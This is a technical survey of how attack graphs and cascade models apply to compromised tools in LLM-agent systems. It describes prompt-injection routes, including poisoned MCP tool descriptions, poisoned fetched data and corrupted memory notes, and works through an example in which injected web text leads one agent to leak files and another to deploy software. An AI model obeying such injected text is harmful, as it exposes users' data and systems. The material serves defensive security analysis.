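# Attack graphs and cascade models applied to compromised tools in LLM-agent systems

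## Agent toolchains and how a compromise enters them

Attack graphs and cascade models are methods for working out what follows when one part of a connected system goes wrong. Network security analysts use attack graphs to find what an intruder can reach from a single foothold. For example, a stolen password may open one machine, which holds the key to another. Network scientists use cascade models to study how one failure spreads, such as an overloaded power line or an infected computer. Researchers have begun to apply both to agents built on large language models (LLMs). These agents fetch web pages, edit files, send mail and hand work to other agents. An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools may be able to influence much of what the agent does afterwards. How much of the older theory applies to agents depends on how they take in text and act on it.

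### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and passes the outcomes back. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, where a person has to confirm an action before it goes ahead. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and memory.

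At the start of a task, the harness assembles a context, a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools with a short description of each. The model reads the context and writes a call to one of the tools. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then rereads the whole context and writes the next call, until it writes a final answer instead.

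A component is any part of an LLM-agent system that an attacker can compromise on its own. Components include single tools; plugins, which bundle tools or instructions for a user to install; memory stores, where an agent leaves notes that it or another agent reads in a later step or session; and sub-agents, which do part of a job for another agent and report back. An agent's toolchain is the set of components it can call and the order in which data passes between them. Permissions determine which files, accounts and access tokens each component may use. Developers often grant broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that the agent can finish its task, as Yang, Yang and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time.

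Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that a Linux Foundation body now governs. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes how a session runs. The application that contains the model, called the host, starts a client that connects to a server offering tools. The client and server first establish which features each supports. The client then requests a list of tools, and the server supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. After that, the agent can call the tools until the session closes. Servers can also request generated text from the host's model or information from the user, so a graph of an MCP connection needs arrows in both directions.

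Stein counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, as cited by Acharya and Gupta. Over that period, the share of tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65%. A misdirected call to one of these tools can do more damage than a misdirected call to a tool that only reads.

### Why a tool's text can act as an instruction

An agent's model needs tool descriptions to choose between tools and tool outputs to adapt to what it finds, so both must influence its behavior. Both arrive as text in the same context as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

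The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, warns against treating prompt injection as a new version of an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database code into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. LLMs have no equivalent separation. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", as the NCSC's technical director put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, so a complete fix may never come. Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training models to prioritise genuine instructions, marking untrusted text as data, and running detectors. The NCSC points out that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. If that is right,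 these defences make a given attack step less likely but do not remove the corresponding link from the attack graph.

The NCSC suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. As UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file and ordinary users did not, so a user who named the billing file as the debugging file could get the compiler to overwrite it. The compiler held authority from both the user and the system. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not which authority justified the write.

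An agent has the same weakness in a more general form. Users could misdirect the compiler only through a file name, but any text in an agent's context can redirect the agent. The permission check passes in both cases because the program does hold the permission. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, says attackers target tools partly because one poisoned tool can give them access to the victim's system through the agent's other tools. The same thing can happen between agents. Yang and colleagues cite work in which a component with few privileges triggers a powerful tool just by sending ordinary language to the agent that holds it.

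### Four kinds of compromise

Malicious code in a tool is the most familiar of the four kinds and the closest to the intrusions that analysts designed attack graphs for. The tool does its advertised job but also does something else, either always or on some trigger. The attacker may have written the tool or altered a software package it depends on. Common package managers allow code to run during installation, so the damage can come before the agent has called the tool. The code runs with the tool's permissions, and the attack works whether or not the model follows any instruction.

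A poisoned description can do harm even if the tool's code is clean. The model reads the description when it receives the list of tools, but the user usually does not see it. Acharya and Gupta recount a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a tool that offered a "fact of the day" could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history. They also cite a benchmark, MCPTox, in which attacks of this type succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but because o1-mini dates from 2024, the figure is a poor guide to current success rates. A server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, so a check at installation offers limited protection.

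A tool can return poisoned data even when it works correctly. If a web-fetch tool accurately returns an attacker's page, auditing or signing the tool's code would not help. Yang and colleagues call this attacker a "man-in-the-environment", someone who publishes text where agents are likely to read it, without tampering with the model, its instructions or its hosting. When tracing how a compromise spreads, the fetch tool still counts as a compromised component because the attacker controls part of its output.

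A corrupted memory entry differs mainly in timing. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday and save a summary, which another session retrieves on Thursday, perhaps with no sign that it came from an untrusted website. Yang and colleagues distinguish attacks that expire with the session from attacks that persist in stored memory. Taking down the page or uninstalling the tool does not remove the memory entry.

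Published lists of agent risks do not always distinguish these kinds. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a top ten of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its fourth entry, ASI04, covers the supply chain. To illustrate it, the list's co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, uses a GitHub tool whose output an attacker has shaped so that the agent treats it as guidance on what to do next. That looks like poisoned data from a tool that is not itself compromised. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies a narrower rule under the same code: a skill, plugin, server, package or similar part must itself be hostile, compromised or tampered with. Counts of "supply-chain" cases from different catalogues may therefore cover different things. A single attack can also involve several kinds in sequence.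 *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), which sorts agent failures into nine overlapping classes, gives the example of a supply-chain compromise that enables a prompt injection, which then leads to privilege escalation.

### Dependencies chosen at run time

Developers of ordinary software can list its supply chain before release, including each library, its version and its supplier. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent acquires many of its dependencies while it is working. In their example, an agent booking a trip to Berlin searches the web for hotels, finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount, and downloads a code library that the blog recommends. Both the blog and the library affect what the agent does, although nobody had vetted either before deployment.

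The paper divides tool use into three phases. In discovery, the agent turns an intention into the name of a tool. An attacker can write a tool description that matches common requests, or register a tool name that models tend to invent. In implementation, the system fetches and loads the code behind the name, which may contain a backdoor. In invocation, the agent runs the tool with particular arguments and credentials. Even the right tool with sound code can do harm in this phase if the arguments come from an attacker. The paper writes invocation as Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ), where T is the tool, θ its arguments, C the execution context, including credentials, o the output, and Δ the side effect on the world.

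Side effects allow corruption to travel between agents. If one agent reads an attacker's text and includes it in something it writes, a second agent that later retrieves that writing also receives the attacker's text, even though both agents took only permitted actions. Yang and colleagues call this a Viral Agent Loop. Engineers usually treat a software supply chain as acyclic, with software moving only from supplier to user. But an agent that writes where other agents read is both a supplier and a user, so the graph can contain cycles.

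The paper synthesizes other people's attacks and does not measure how often such loops close in practice. Its claim that an agent's supply chain cannot be enumerated also seems too strong in general. A developer can fix the list of tools in advance, so that the tools at least form a finite graph. The web pages and documents those tools retrieve are much harder to list, and an analyst may have to represent them all as a single node marked "untrusted".

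### Cascading failures

The OWASP list has a separate entry for this kind of spread, ASI08, "Cascading Failures". Sotiropoulos's slides, on a page still marked as a release candidate, define it as "a single fault or malicious event" that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". In the accompanying example, which involves no attacker, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the defence agents downstream accept the alert, and their automated responses shut down parts of a healthy network.

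The definition is loose because it sets no minimum number of agents and no measure of amplification. The explanation of how cascades happen repeats the slides' text on memory poisoning almost word for word. The Registry's working rule is broader in one respect, since a fault in a single agent can qualify if it crosses from one session to the next. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, says that its risks are not theoretical and gives a named case for six of the ten, but not for cascading failures.

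### A worked example and three questions

A small example helps show what a model of spread has to predict. Agent A has a web-fetch tool F, a file reader R and a mail sender M, and it writes notes to a memory store S. Agent B reads S and is allowed to deploy software. At the start, an attacker controls only what F returns. In version 1, A only writes to S and B only reads from it. In version 2, both agents read from and write to S.

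A cautious analysis of what an attacker can reach assumes that any text an agent reads can redirect it, and that a redirected agent can use every tool it has. F's output enters A's context, so it can lead A to open a private file with R and send it out with M, although nothing is wrong with either tool. A can also leave a note in S that B reads before deploying something. Logical attack graphs suit this analysis because they derive each new privilege from the facts it depends on. The table shows what the attacker can reach from three starting points.

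| Attacker starts at | Reach in version 1 | Reach in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | A, R, M, S, B, deployment | the same |
| S | B, deployment | A, F, R, M, B, deployment |
| B | deployment | S, A, F, R, M, deployment |

The second version gives an attacker who starts at B much more reach, because B can now write notes that A will read. It adds no reach for an attacker who starts at F.

The probability of each step has to be measured. Expert rankings are a poor substitute. OWASP's August 2026 list for LLM applications put prompt injection first, although relatively few incidents are on record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). To use invented figures, suppose A follows the text from F in half of all runs and copies it into S in 40% of those, and B acts on the note half the time. The chance of an unwanted deployment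 is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10% per run, and the chance of at least one in twenty independent runs is about 88%. Real runs are unlikely to be independent, since the same model may well react to the same page in the same way each time.

Cascade models describe how far and how fast corruption spreads, and how long it lasts. In these respects the two versions differ even when the attacker starts at F. In version 1, an administrator can remove the corruption by disconnecting F, deleting the bad notes from S and restarting both agents. In version 2, B may already have written the same content back to S in different words, and A may have read it and saved it again, so deleting only the original note may leave copies behind. Whether the corruption dies out depends on whether the agents make new copies faster than someone finds and removes the old ones.

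## Attack graphs: construction and calculation

Security analysts first drew the steps of an attack as an attack tree, a form that Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways of reaching it. For example, a thief who wants a computer chained to a desk can cut the cable or open the lock. These are OR branches, because either is enough. If cutting the cable sets off an alarm, the thief must both disable the alarm and cut the cable, so these are AND branches.

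Attack trees suit a single goal with a few routes to it. Computer networks are harder to model this way because an attacker may start on one machine, move to two others and return to the first with more access. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) pointed out that fault trees, a similar method used in engineering, cannot represent such loops, and proposed a graph instead.

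### State graphs and their size

Each node in Swiler and Phillips's graph is a stage of an attack, defined by the machines the attacker has reached, the level of access on each, and the changes the attacker has made so far. Each edge is one action, taken by the attacker or by an unwitting helper who, for example, runs a planted program. The software builds the graph from a library of attack templates, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills, working either backwards from a goal or forwards from a foothold. Vulnerability scanners of the time listed each machine's weaknesses but did not show how an attacker could combine them.

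In 2002, professional attack testers still drew attack graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, instead built them with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can enter for any that break a given rule. Model checkers normally stop at the first violation, but Jha, Sheyner and Wing modified one to return every violation, as they describe in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). The resulting graph covers all the attacks possible in the model and leaves out any state from which the attacker can no longer succeed.

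This method scales poorly because each state describes the whole network. A network with n yes-or-no attributes has up to 2ⁿ states. Twenty machines, each either compromised or not, give just over a million states, and thirty give more than a billion. Most of these states differ only in which break-ins have happened so far, and an attacker who can compromise the machines in any order reaches the same final state regardless of the order.

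Not every state is reachable, but attack graphs still grow very quickly in practice. Jha and colleagues began with an example of two target hosts and four types of attack. When they added two hosts, four more attacks, some new vulnerabilities and adjustable firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on a network of ten hosts with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

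### Monotonicity

In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik avoided the state explosion by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege already gained. The analysis can then keep a single list of what the attacker has. It starts the list with the facts that hold at the outset, adds any privilege whose preconditions are on the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each of the n attributes can switch from "no" to "yes" only once, so there are at most n additions. The order of the steps doesn't matter because no gain rules out another. For the twenty machines, the analysis stores twenty facts instead of a million states.

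The assumption is sometimes false. Jha and colleagues model an attack that takes over a machine through its remote-login service and, as a side effect, stops the service. Any later step that needs the service is then impossible, but a monotonic analysis would still treat the service as available. The analysis therefore over-approximates and can include paths that could never occur. It does not miss any path in the model, provided that no step depends on something being absent. An analyst who wants to show that a network is safe can usually accept this error, because it overstates what an attacker can do.

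*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on monotonicity cannot represent real-world situations, and offers a more expressive method that still scales better than model checking. Ou, Boyer and McQueen reply that nearly all attacks stem from the network's configuration, and that these root causes can be written as simple logical conditions even when the details of the attack are not monotonic. This defence is reasonable for a tool meant to find misconfigurations, but weaker if the analyst wants to know how long an attacker keeps a foothold. For example, an LLM agent may lose injected text when its session ends, and a monotonic model cannot represent that loss.

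### How MulVAL derives an attack

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a network analyser built on the same assumption. It uses Datalog, a logic language in which programs are made up of facts and if-then rules. Most of the facts come from existing tools. A scanner on each machine reports vulnerable programs and how the machine is set up, and a public database supplies the effect of each vulnerability. A firewall manager can supply the list of permitted connections. The administrator adds who owns which accounts and who may see which data.

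The rules describe general methods of attack, so they rarely need to change when someone reports a new bug. A simplified version of one of them is:

```
runs_code(Attacker, Host) if
    vulnerable(Host, Program)
    and listens_on(Program, Port)
    and can_reach(Attacker, Host, Port)
```

The words in brackets are variables, so the rule applies to any combination of attacker, host, program and port that meets all three conditions. Its conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

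The 2005 paper works through an attack on a network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. The attacker can reach the web server from the internet and run code on it through a vulnerable program. The firewall lets the web server connect to the file server, which is also vulnerable, so the attacker can take over the file server and change its files. The workstation loads its programs from the file server, so a user will eventually run an altered program, which gives the attacker control of the workstation and access to the project plan stored on it. MulVAL then checks this result against the administrator's policy, which bars outsiders from reading the plan, and reports a violation.

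Some rules depend on each other. An attacker who can run code with full privileges on a machine can change its files, and one who can change its files can get code to run. MulVAL avoids looping endlessly by storing each derived fact and computing it only once.

MulVAL also analyzed part of a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one led to a policy violation. The other three required an attacker to already have an account on the machine, and only trusted people had accounts. A plain list of vulnerabilities would not have shown this difference, which let the administrators patch only the one that mattered and avoid the reboot that patching the others would have required.

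In 2006, Ou and colleagues extended MulVAL to output a complete logical attack graph, which has nodes for facts and nodes for applications of rules. A rule node is an AND node, so all the facts below it must hold. A derived fact is an OR node, so any one of the rule nodes below it is enough to establish it. A logical graph shows why each step of an attack is possible, tracing it back to particular settings that an administrator could change, whereas a state graph shows how the attack unfolds.

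The size of this graph grows with the square of the number of hosts, N. Under MulVAL's rule for moving through a network, an attacker who runs code on one host can reach any other host to which the first may connect. Each of the two hosts could be any of the N, so there are at most about N² ways to apply the rule, and no other MulVAL rule has a count that grows faster. The timings in the 2005 paper fit this pattern, since the analysis took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 hosts and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, about four times as long. Building the full graph was somewhat slower, and the time grew at a rate between N² and N³ for networks in which every host could reach every other.

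Analysts can reduce the graph's size further by grouping machines that can all reach each other. Singhal and Ou (2011) report in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* that tools using this method have produced graphs for tens of thousands of hosts within a minute. These timings don't show whether the predicted attacks would work, which Sommestad and Sandström later tested for MulVAL.

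### Reachability and cut sets

The simplest calculation on an attack graph is reachability, or whether the attacker can get to a given goal. In a state graph, this is an ordinary search from the starting state. In a logical graph, the program counts the unmet preconditions for each rule node and marks the rule's conclusion as reachable when the count falls to zero. Both methods take time proportional to the size of the graph. An administrator can test a proposed set of fixes just as quickly by deleting the steps they would prevent and repeating the calculation.

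MulVAL applies the same approach to bugs that nobody has found yet. It inserts an imaginary vulnerability into each program in turn and checks whether the policy still holds. For 1,000 hosts running 20 kinds of program, testing one imaginary bug at a time took 12 seconds, and testing all pairs took 273 seconds.

Choosing the best set of fixes is much harder. A cut set is a set of links or conditions whose removal blocks every path to a harm. It is minimal if every item in it is needed. An analyst can quickly find a minimal cut set by starting with all the links or conditions and discarding unneeded ones one at a time, but another cut set may have fewer items. Jha and colleagues show that finding the smallest cut set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

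Jha and colleagues rewrite the task of finding a cut as the hitting set problem. Each complete attack uses some set of steps, and a cut must contain at least one step from each of these sets. If one attack uses steps {1, 2}, another {2, 3} and a third {3, 4}, then removing steps 2 and 3 blocks all three attacks, while removing any single step does not. The number of such sets can be enormous in real graphs. Jha and colleagues draw a graph whose size grows only in proportion to n but which contains an attack for every subset of n steps.

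The problem is hard partly because one fix can remove many edges at once. If each edge needed its own fix and each step had a single precondition, standard network-flow algorithms would find the smallest cut easily.

A greedy method gives a usable approximation by repeatedly removing the step that appears in the most attacks not yet blocked. If no step appears in more than d attacks, the method removes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of steps. For d = 100 that factor is about 5.2, so the guarantee is loose. Counting the attacks that use each step can also be slow, although Jha and colleagues show that it is fast for graphs without cycles in which no attack repeats a step.

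The smallest set of fixes may not be the cheapest either. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2012), Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray note that administrators often lack the budget to close every path. They use a genetic algorithm to look for good compromises between the cost of the fixes and the damage still possible.

### Probabilities

Reachability doesn't distinguish an attack that nearly always works from one that rarely does. Swiler and Phillips proposed giving each edge a probability of success. If the steps are independent, the probability of a path is the product of its edges' probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path. Swiler and Phillips recommend examining all the paths that come close to the best one, because the probabilities are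 only estimates.

An attacker may have several routes to the same goal, so the likeliest path understates the danger. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), give each exploit e an individual score p(e), the chance that an attacker can and will carry it out once its preconditions hold. They then calculate a cumulative score P, the chance that the attacker gets that far in this particular network. If an exploit needs two conditions, then

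P(e) = P(c₁) × P(c₂) × p(e).

If either of two exploits can establish a condition, then

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂).

In one example, an attacker has a 0.8 chance of getting a machine to trust an outside computer and a 0.9 chance of then logging in remotely, so this route has a 0.72 chance of success. A second route, through a flaw in another service, has a 0.1 chance. The chance of getting onto the machine by at least one route is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748.

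Cycles need special treatment because an attacker who returns to a node could otherwise be counted twice. Wang and colleagues count only the first arrival, which works for finding out whether a component will ever be compromised. But when two agents keep rewriting each other's notes, this method discards the repeat visits, which help determine how long the corruption lasts.

The formulas assume independence, and Wang and colleagues leave removing that assumption to future work. The assumption can fail even if the individual exploits are independent, because two routes may share a step. The calculated risk can then be too high or too low. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a password that opens two machines, and either machine leads straight to a database. The chance of reaching the database is 50%, since everything depends on the password. Treating the two routes as independent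 gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%. If the attacker needed both machines, the true chance would still be 50%, but multiplying the probabilities would give 25%.

Bayesian attack graphs account for shared causes that appear in the graph. Poolsappasit and colleagues treat each node as a random variable that is either true (compromised) or false, with a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' states. At an AND node, the probability is zero unless all the parents are compromised, in which case it is the product of the exploits' success rates. At an OR node, it is one minus the probability that every available exploit fails. With two compromised parents and success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability at an OR node is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the password example, the network calculates the outcome with and without the password stolen, then averages the two results, weighted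 by the probability of each case, which gives the correct 50%.

An administrator who detects an intrusion at one node can also use these graphs to update the probabilities of its causes and consequences throughout the graph. This update can require a lot of computation in large networks, and Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues propose more efficient algorithms in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*.

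Better algorithms do not improve the probabilities used as inputs. Poolsappasit and colleagues use the administrator's judgment to set the probability that an attacker will appear at an entry point. They estimate the difficulty of exploits from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Singhal and Ou describe that scale as a measure of how much concern a vulnerability warrants compared with others. Converting a ranking of concern into a success rate is guesswork, so a result given to three decimal places can look more precise than it is.

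### Identity paths

The most widely used attack graphs today rely on few of these probabilities and often on no software flaws. Their nodes are user accounts, groups and machines, and their edges are permissions, group memberships and current logins. An attacker who takes over one machine can steal the credentials of anyone logged in there, use them to enter other machines, and steal more credentials there. Heat-ray, a research system from 2009, searched for small sets of permissions whose removal would break up these chains in large organisations. Attackers and defenders both use BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016, to map such paths through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts.

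Identity graphs are probably a closer match for LLM agents than graphs of software bugs. In attacks on both identity systems and LLM agents, the attacker advances by getting something with legitimate permissions to use them.

### The two-agent example

Version 1 of the two-agent system can be written in MulVAL's style. As before, F fetches web pages for agent A, R reads files, M sends mail, and S holds the notes that A leaves for agent B. MulVAL's original rules do not cover an agent that obeys text it has read, so the analyst has to add rules for this, as the agent framework ATAG does. Here G stands for any agent and X for any source of text.

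```
Facts
controls(attacker, F)
acts_on(A, F)       acts_on(B, S)
can_call(A, R)      can_call(A, M)
writes(A, S)        can_deploy(B)

Rules
1. corrupted(X)   if controls(attacker, X)
2. redirected(G)  if acts_on(G, X) and corrupted(X)
3. corrupted(X)   if redirected(G) and writes(G, X)
4. leaked_files   if redirected(G) and can_call(G, R)
                  and can_call(G, M)
5. deployment     if redirected(G) and can_deploy(G)
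```

Rule 1 makes F corrupted. A acts on text from F, so rule 2 makes A redirected. A can call both R and M, so rule 4 gives the first harm, leaked files. A also writes to S, so rule 3 makes S corrupted. B acts on what it reads from S, so rule 2 makes B redirected, and rule 5 gives the second harm, a rogue deployment.

Suppose A follows the injected text in 30% of runs, B follows a corrupted note 50% of the time, and every later call succeeds. These figures are invented for illustration. The probability of leaked files is then 0.30, and the probability of a rogue deployment is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

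The two harms share a cause, since neither can happen unless A obeys. Every run that ends in a deployment also leaks the files, so the chance of both in the same run is 0.15. Multiplying 0.30 by 0.15, as if the harms were independent, would give 0.045. The chance of at least one harm is 0.30, whereas the formula for independent events gives 0.405. A Bayesian graph gives the correct value in both cases. An administrator can also use it to update the probabilities after an alert. After a leak, the chance of a rogue deployment rises from 0.15 to 0.50, and after a rogue deployment, the leak is certain.

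A cause outside the graph can still make the result wrong. If A and B run on the same language model, the texts that fool one may tend to fool the other. The 50% for B is safe to use if someone measured it on notes that A wrote after obeying an attacker. If it comes from separate tests of B on other texts, the chance of a deployment could be anywhere from 0, if B resists every text that fools A, to 30%, if every such text also fools B.

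The cut sets follow from the derivation. The derivation starts from the assumption that the attacker controls F, so the administrator can remove only the other six facts.

| Harm to block | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Leaked files | A acts on F's output; or A can call R; or A can call M |
| Rogue deployment | A acts on F's output; or A writes to S; or B acts on notes in S; or B can deploy |
| Both | A acts on F's output; or one of {A can call R, A can call M} together with one of {A writes to S, B acts on notes in S, B can deploy} |

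Stopping A from acting on F's output blocks both harms with one cut. Any other way to block both takes two cuts, and six pairs would work. The greedy method would choose the single cut first, because A acting on F's output is the only fact that both attacks use.

It may still be the worse choice in practice. Unless the administrator disconnects F, they would have to train or filter A to ignore the attacker's text, and those defences work only some of the time. A filter that cut the chance of A following that text from 30% to 3% would leave a 3% chance of a leak and a 1.5% chance of a rogue deployment. Removing the mail tool from A and the deployment permission from B takes two cuts, but ordinary software can enforce both without relying on how the model responds.

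The single cut also depends on rule 3, under which A corrupts S only after being redirected. But A might copy a passage from the web page into its notes while summarizing it honestly. If it did so in every run, B would see the attacker's text whether or not A had obeyed it, and the chance of a rogue deployment would rise from 15% to 50%. Teaching A to ignore instructions from F would then prevent the leak but leave the chance of a rogue deployment at 50%.

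## Cascade models: thresholds, overload, dependence and contagion

Cascade models follow a network through time, so they can include recovery and repeated corruption, which monotonic attack graphs leave out. The analyst chooses a rule for when a component fails, marks one or more components as failed, and applies the rule step by step to see how far the failures spread.

A component can fail by losing availability or integrity. It loses availability when it stops working, as when a search server no longer answers, and then harms its neighbours only by its absence. It loses integrity when it keeps working but an attacker controls its output or behaviour, so what it sends harms its neighbours. Overload and mutual-dependence models cover lost availability. Threshold-adoption and contagion models can describe lost integrity, which is the usual result of a prompt injection.

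### Overload after rerouting

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, model networks that carry something, such as electricity or data. In each step, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α) × L,

where L is the load at the start and α is the spare margin. With α = 0.2, a node that starts with 100 paths can carry 120. When a node fails, its traffic moves to the next-shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again. Failed nodes never return.

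Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. With α = 0.2, removing the single busiest node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry light loads. Networks in which every node had three links survived both kinds of removal with 5% spare capacity. A large cascade therefore needs an uneven distribution of load and the loss of one of the busiest nodes. Motter and Lai got similar results on maps of the internet and the western US power grid, but these were also simulations. Later researchers compared such models with records of real blackouts.

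Overload can cascade through an agent system if calls move automatically from a failed component to a substitute with limited capacity. Suppose 50 agents share two search servers, each able to serve 30 agents. If one server fails and the harness sends every call to the other, the second server is overloaded, and agents that retry failed calls add to the load. Overload models fit the details less well, because agents choose a substitute by reading tool descriptions, and an overloaded server usually rejects some calls for a while instead of failing permanently.

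A poisoned tool that keeps responding causes no rerouting, so this model does not apply to most prompt injections. It applies when corrupted content leads to an outage. In OWASP's false-alert example, an analyst would need one model for how the alert spreads between agents and another for the effects of the shutdown.

### Mutual dependence

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) consider power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need electricity from the stations. Each station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. The stations also have random links to each other, as do the computers. A node (a station or computer) works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's giant component, the connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of that network's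 nodes.

Suppose that the nodes in each network have four links on average, and that half the stations fail. The failures then go through several rounds, which can be calculated from the model's equations:

1. The loss of half the stations breaks up the power network. Only 40% of the original stations are still in its giant component, and the rest stop working.
2. The partners of all the failed stations stop too. The computers have different links from the stations, so their network breaks in different places, and only 25% of the computers are left in its giant component.
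3. More stations lose their partners, which leaves 13% of them working.
4. The computer network no longer has a giant component, and everything stops.

If the stations had not depended on the computers, the damage would have ended after the first round, with 40% of them working.

Whether a network collapses depends on p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, and ⟨k⟩, the mean number of links per node. A single random network keeps a giant component if p is above 1/⟨k⟩. Two fully interdependent networks need p above about 2.4554/⟨k⟩. With four links per node, a single network can survive the loss of almost 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

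The pair also collapses more abruptly. Let P be the fraction of nodes still working at the end, and f the chance that none of a node's links in one network leads to a working node. In a random network, f = exp(−⟨k⟩P). A node in a single network must survive the initial damage and have a link to a working node, so P = p(1 − f). In the coupled pair it needs such a link in both networks, so P = p(1 − f)². When P is very small, 1 − f is close to ⟨k⟩P. The single-network equation becomes P ≈ p⟨k⟩P, which can hold for a tiny P when p is near 1/⟨k⟩, so the giant component can shrink gradually to nothing. The equation for the pair becomes P ≈ p⟨k⟩²P², which has no solution for a tiny nonzero P. With an average of four links per node in each network, about 31% of the nodes still work just above the threshold, and none do just below it.

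Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they are a weakness in the coupled model because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Full dependence is an extreme assumption. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only some nodes depend on a partner. If both networks are randomly linked and well connected, and every node in the second depends on the first, the collapse becomes gradual once fewer than about 21% of the first network's nodes depend on the second. For networks laid out as square grids, *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds an abrupt collapse at any level of dependence above zero.

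Components that stop when a partner stops are common in agent systems, but the dependence mostly runs one way. An agent stops if the company hosting its model has an outage, but the company keeps running if the agent stops. A coordinator and its sub-agents can depend on each other if it waits for their reports and they wait for its instructions. Even then, the dependence may be only partial, because the harness may report a timeout and let the model try something else. The giant-component rule has no clear counterpart in agent systems, since two agents that lose contact with the others can often carry on with their own task. The sharp threshold is a property of very large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that it blurs over a range proportional to 1/√N for N nodes, so a toolchain of ten components would hardly have a sharp threshold.

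### Threshold adoption

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models people who choose between two options by looking at what others do. Each person has k neighbours and a threshold φ, and switches once at least a fraction φ of those neighbours have switched. Nobody switches back, so the model is monotonic in the same sense as an attack graph. A "failure" in this model is just a change of state, such as adopting a new fashion or a false belief.

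Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single neighbour can tip it, which requires 1/k to be at least φ, where k is the node's number of neighbours and φ is its threshold. If φ is 0.18, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one neighbour is 20% of them, but a node with six is not. One node can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that covers a sizeable part of the network. This happens only within a certain range of connectivity, because with too few links the network is in pieces and with too many almost no node is vulnerable.

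Near the upper end of that range, large cascades are rare but very large when they occur. In one set of 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes, with about six neighbours per node, Watts saw one large cascade, which spread to the whole network. Someone who had seen only the other 999 trials would have judged the system very stable.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that extra links have opposite effects in Watts's model and in contagion. Under Watts's rule, each additional neighbour dilutes the influence of the others, whereas in contagion it is another chance to catch the disease.

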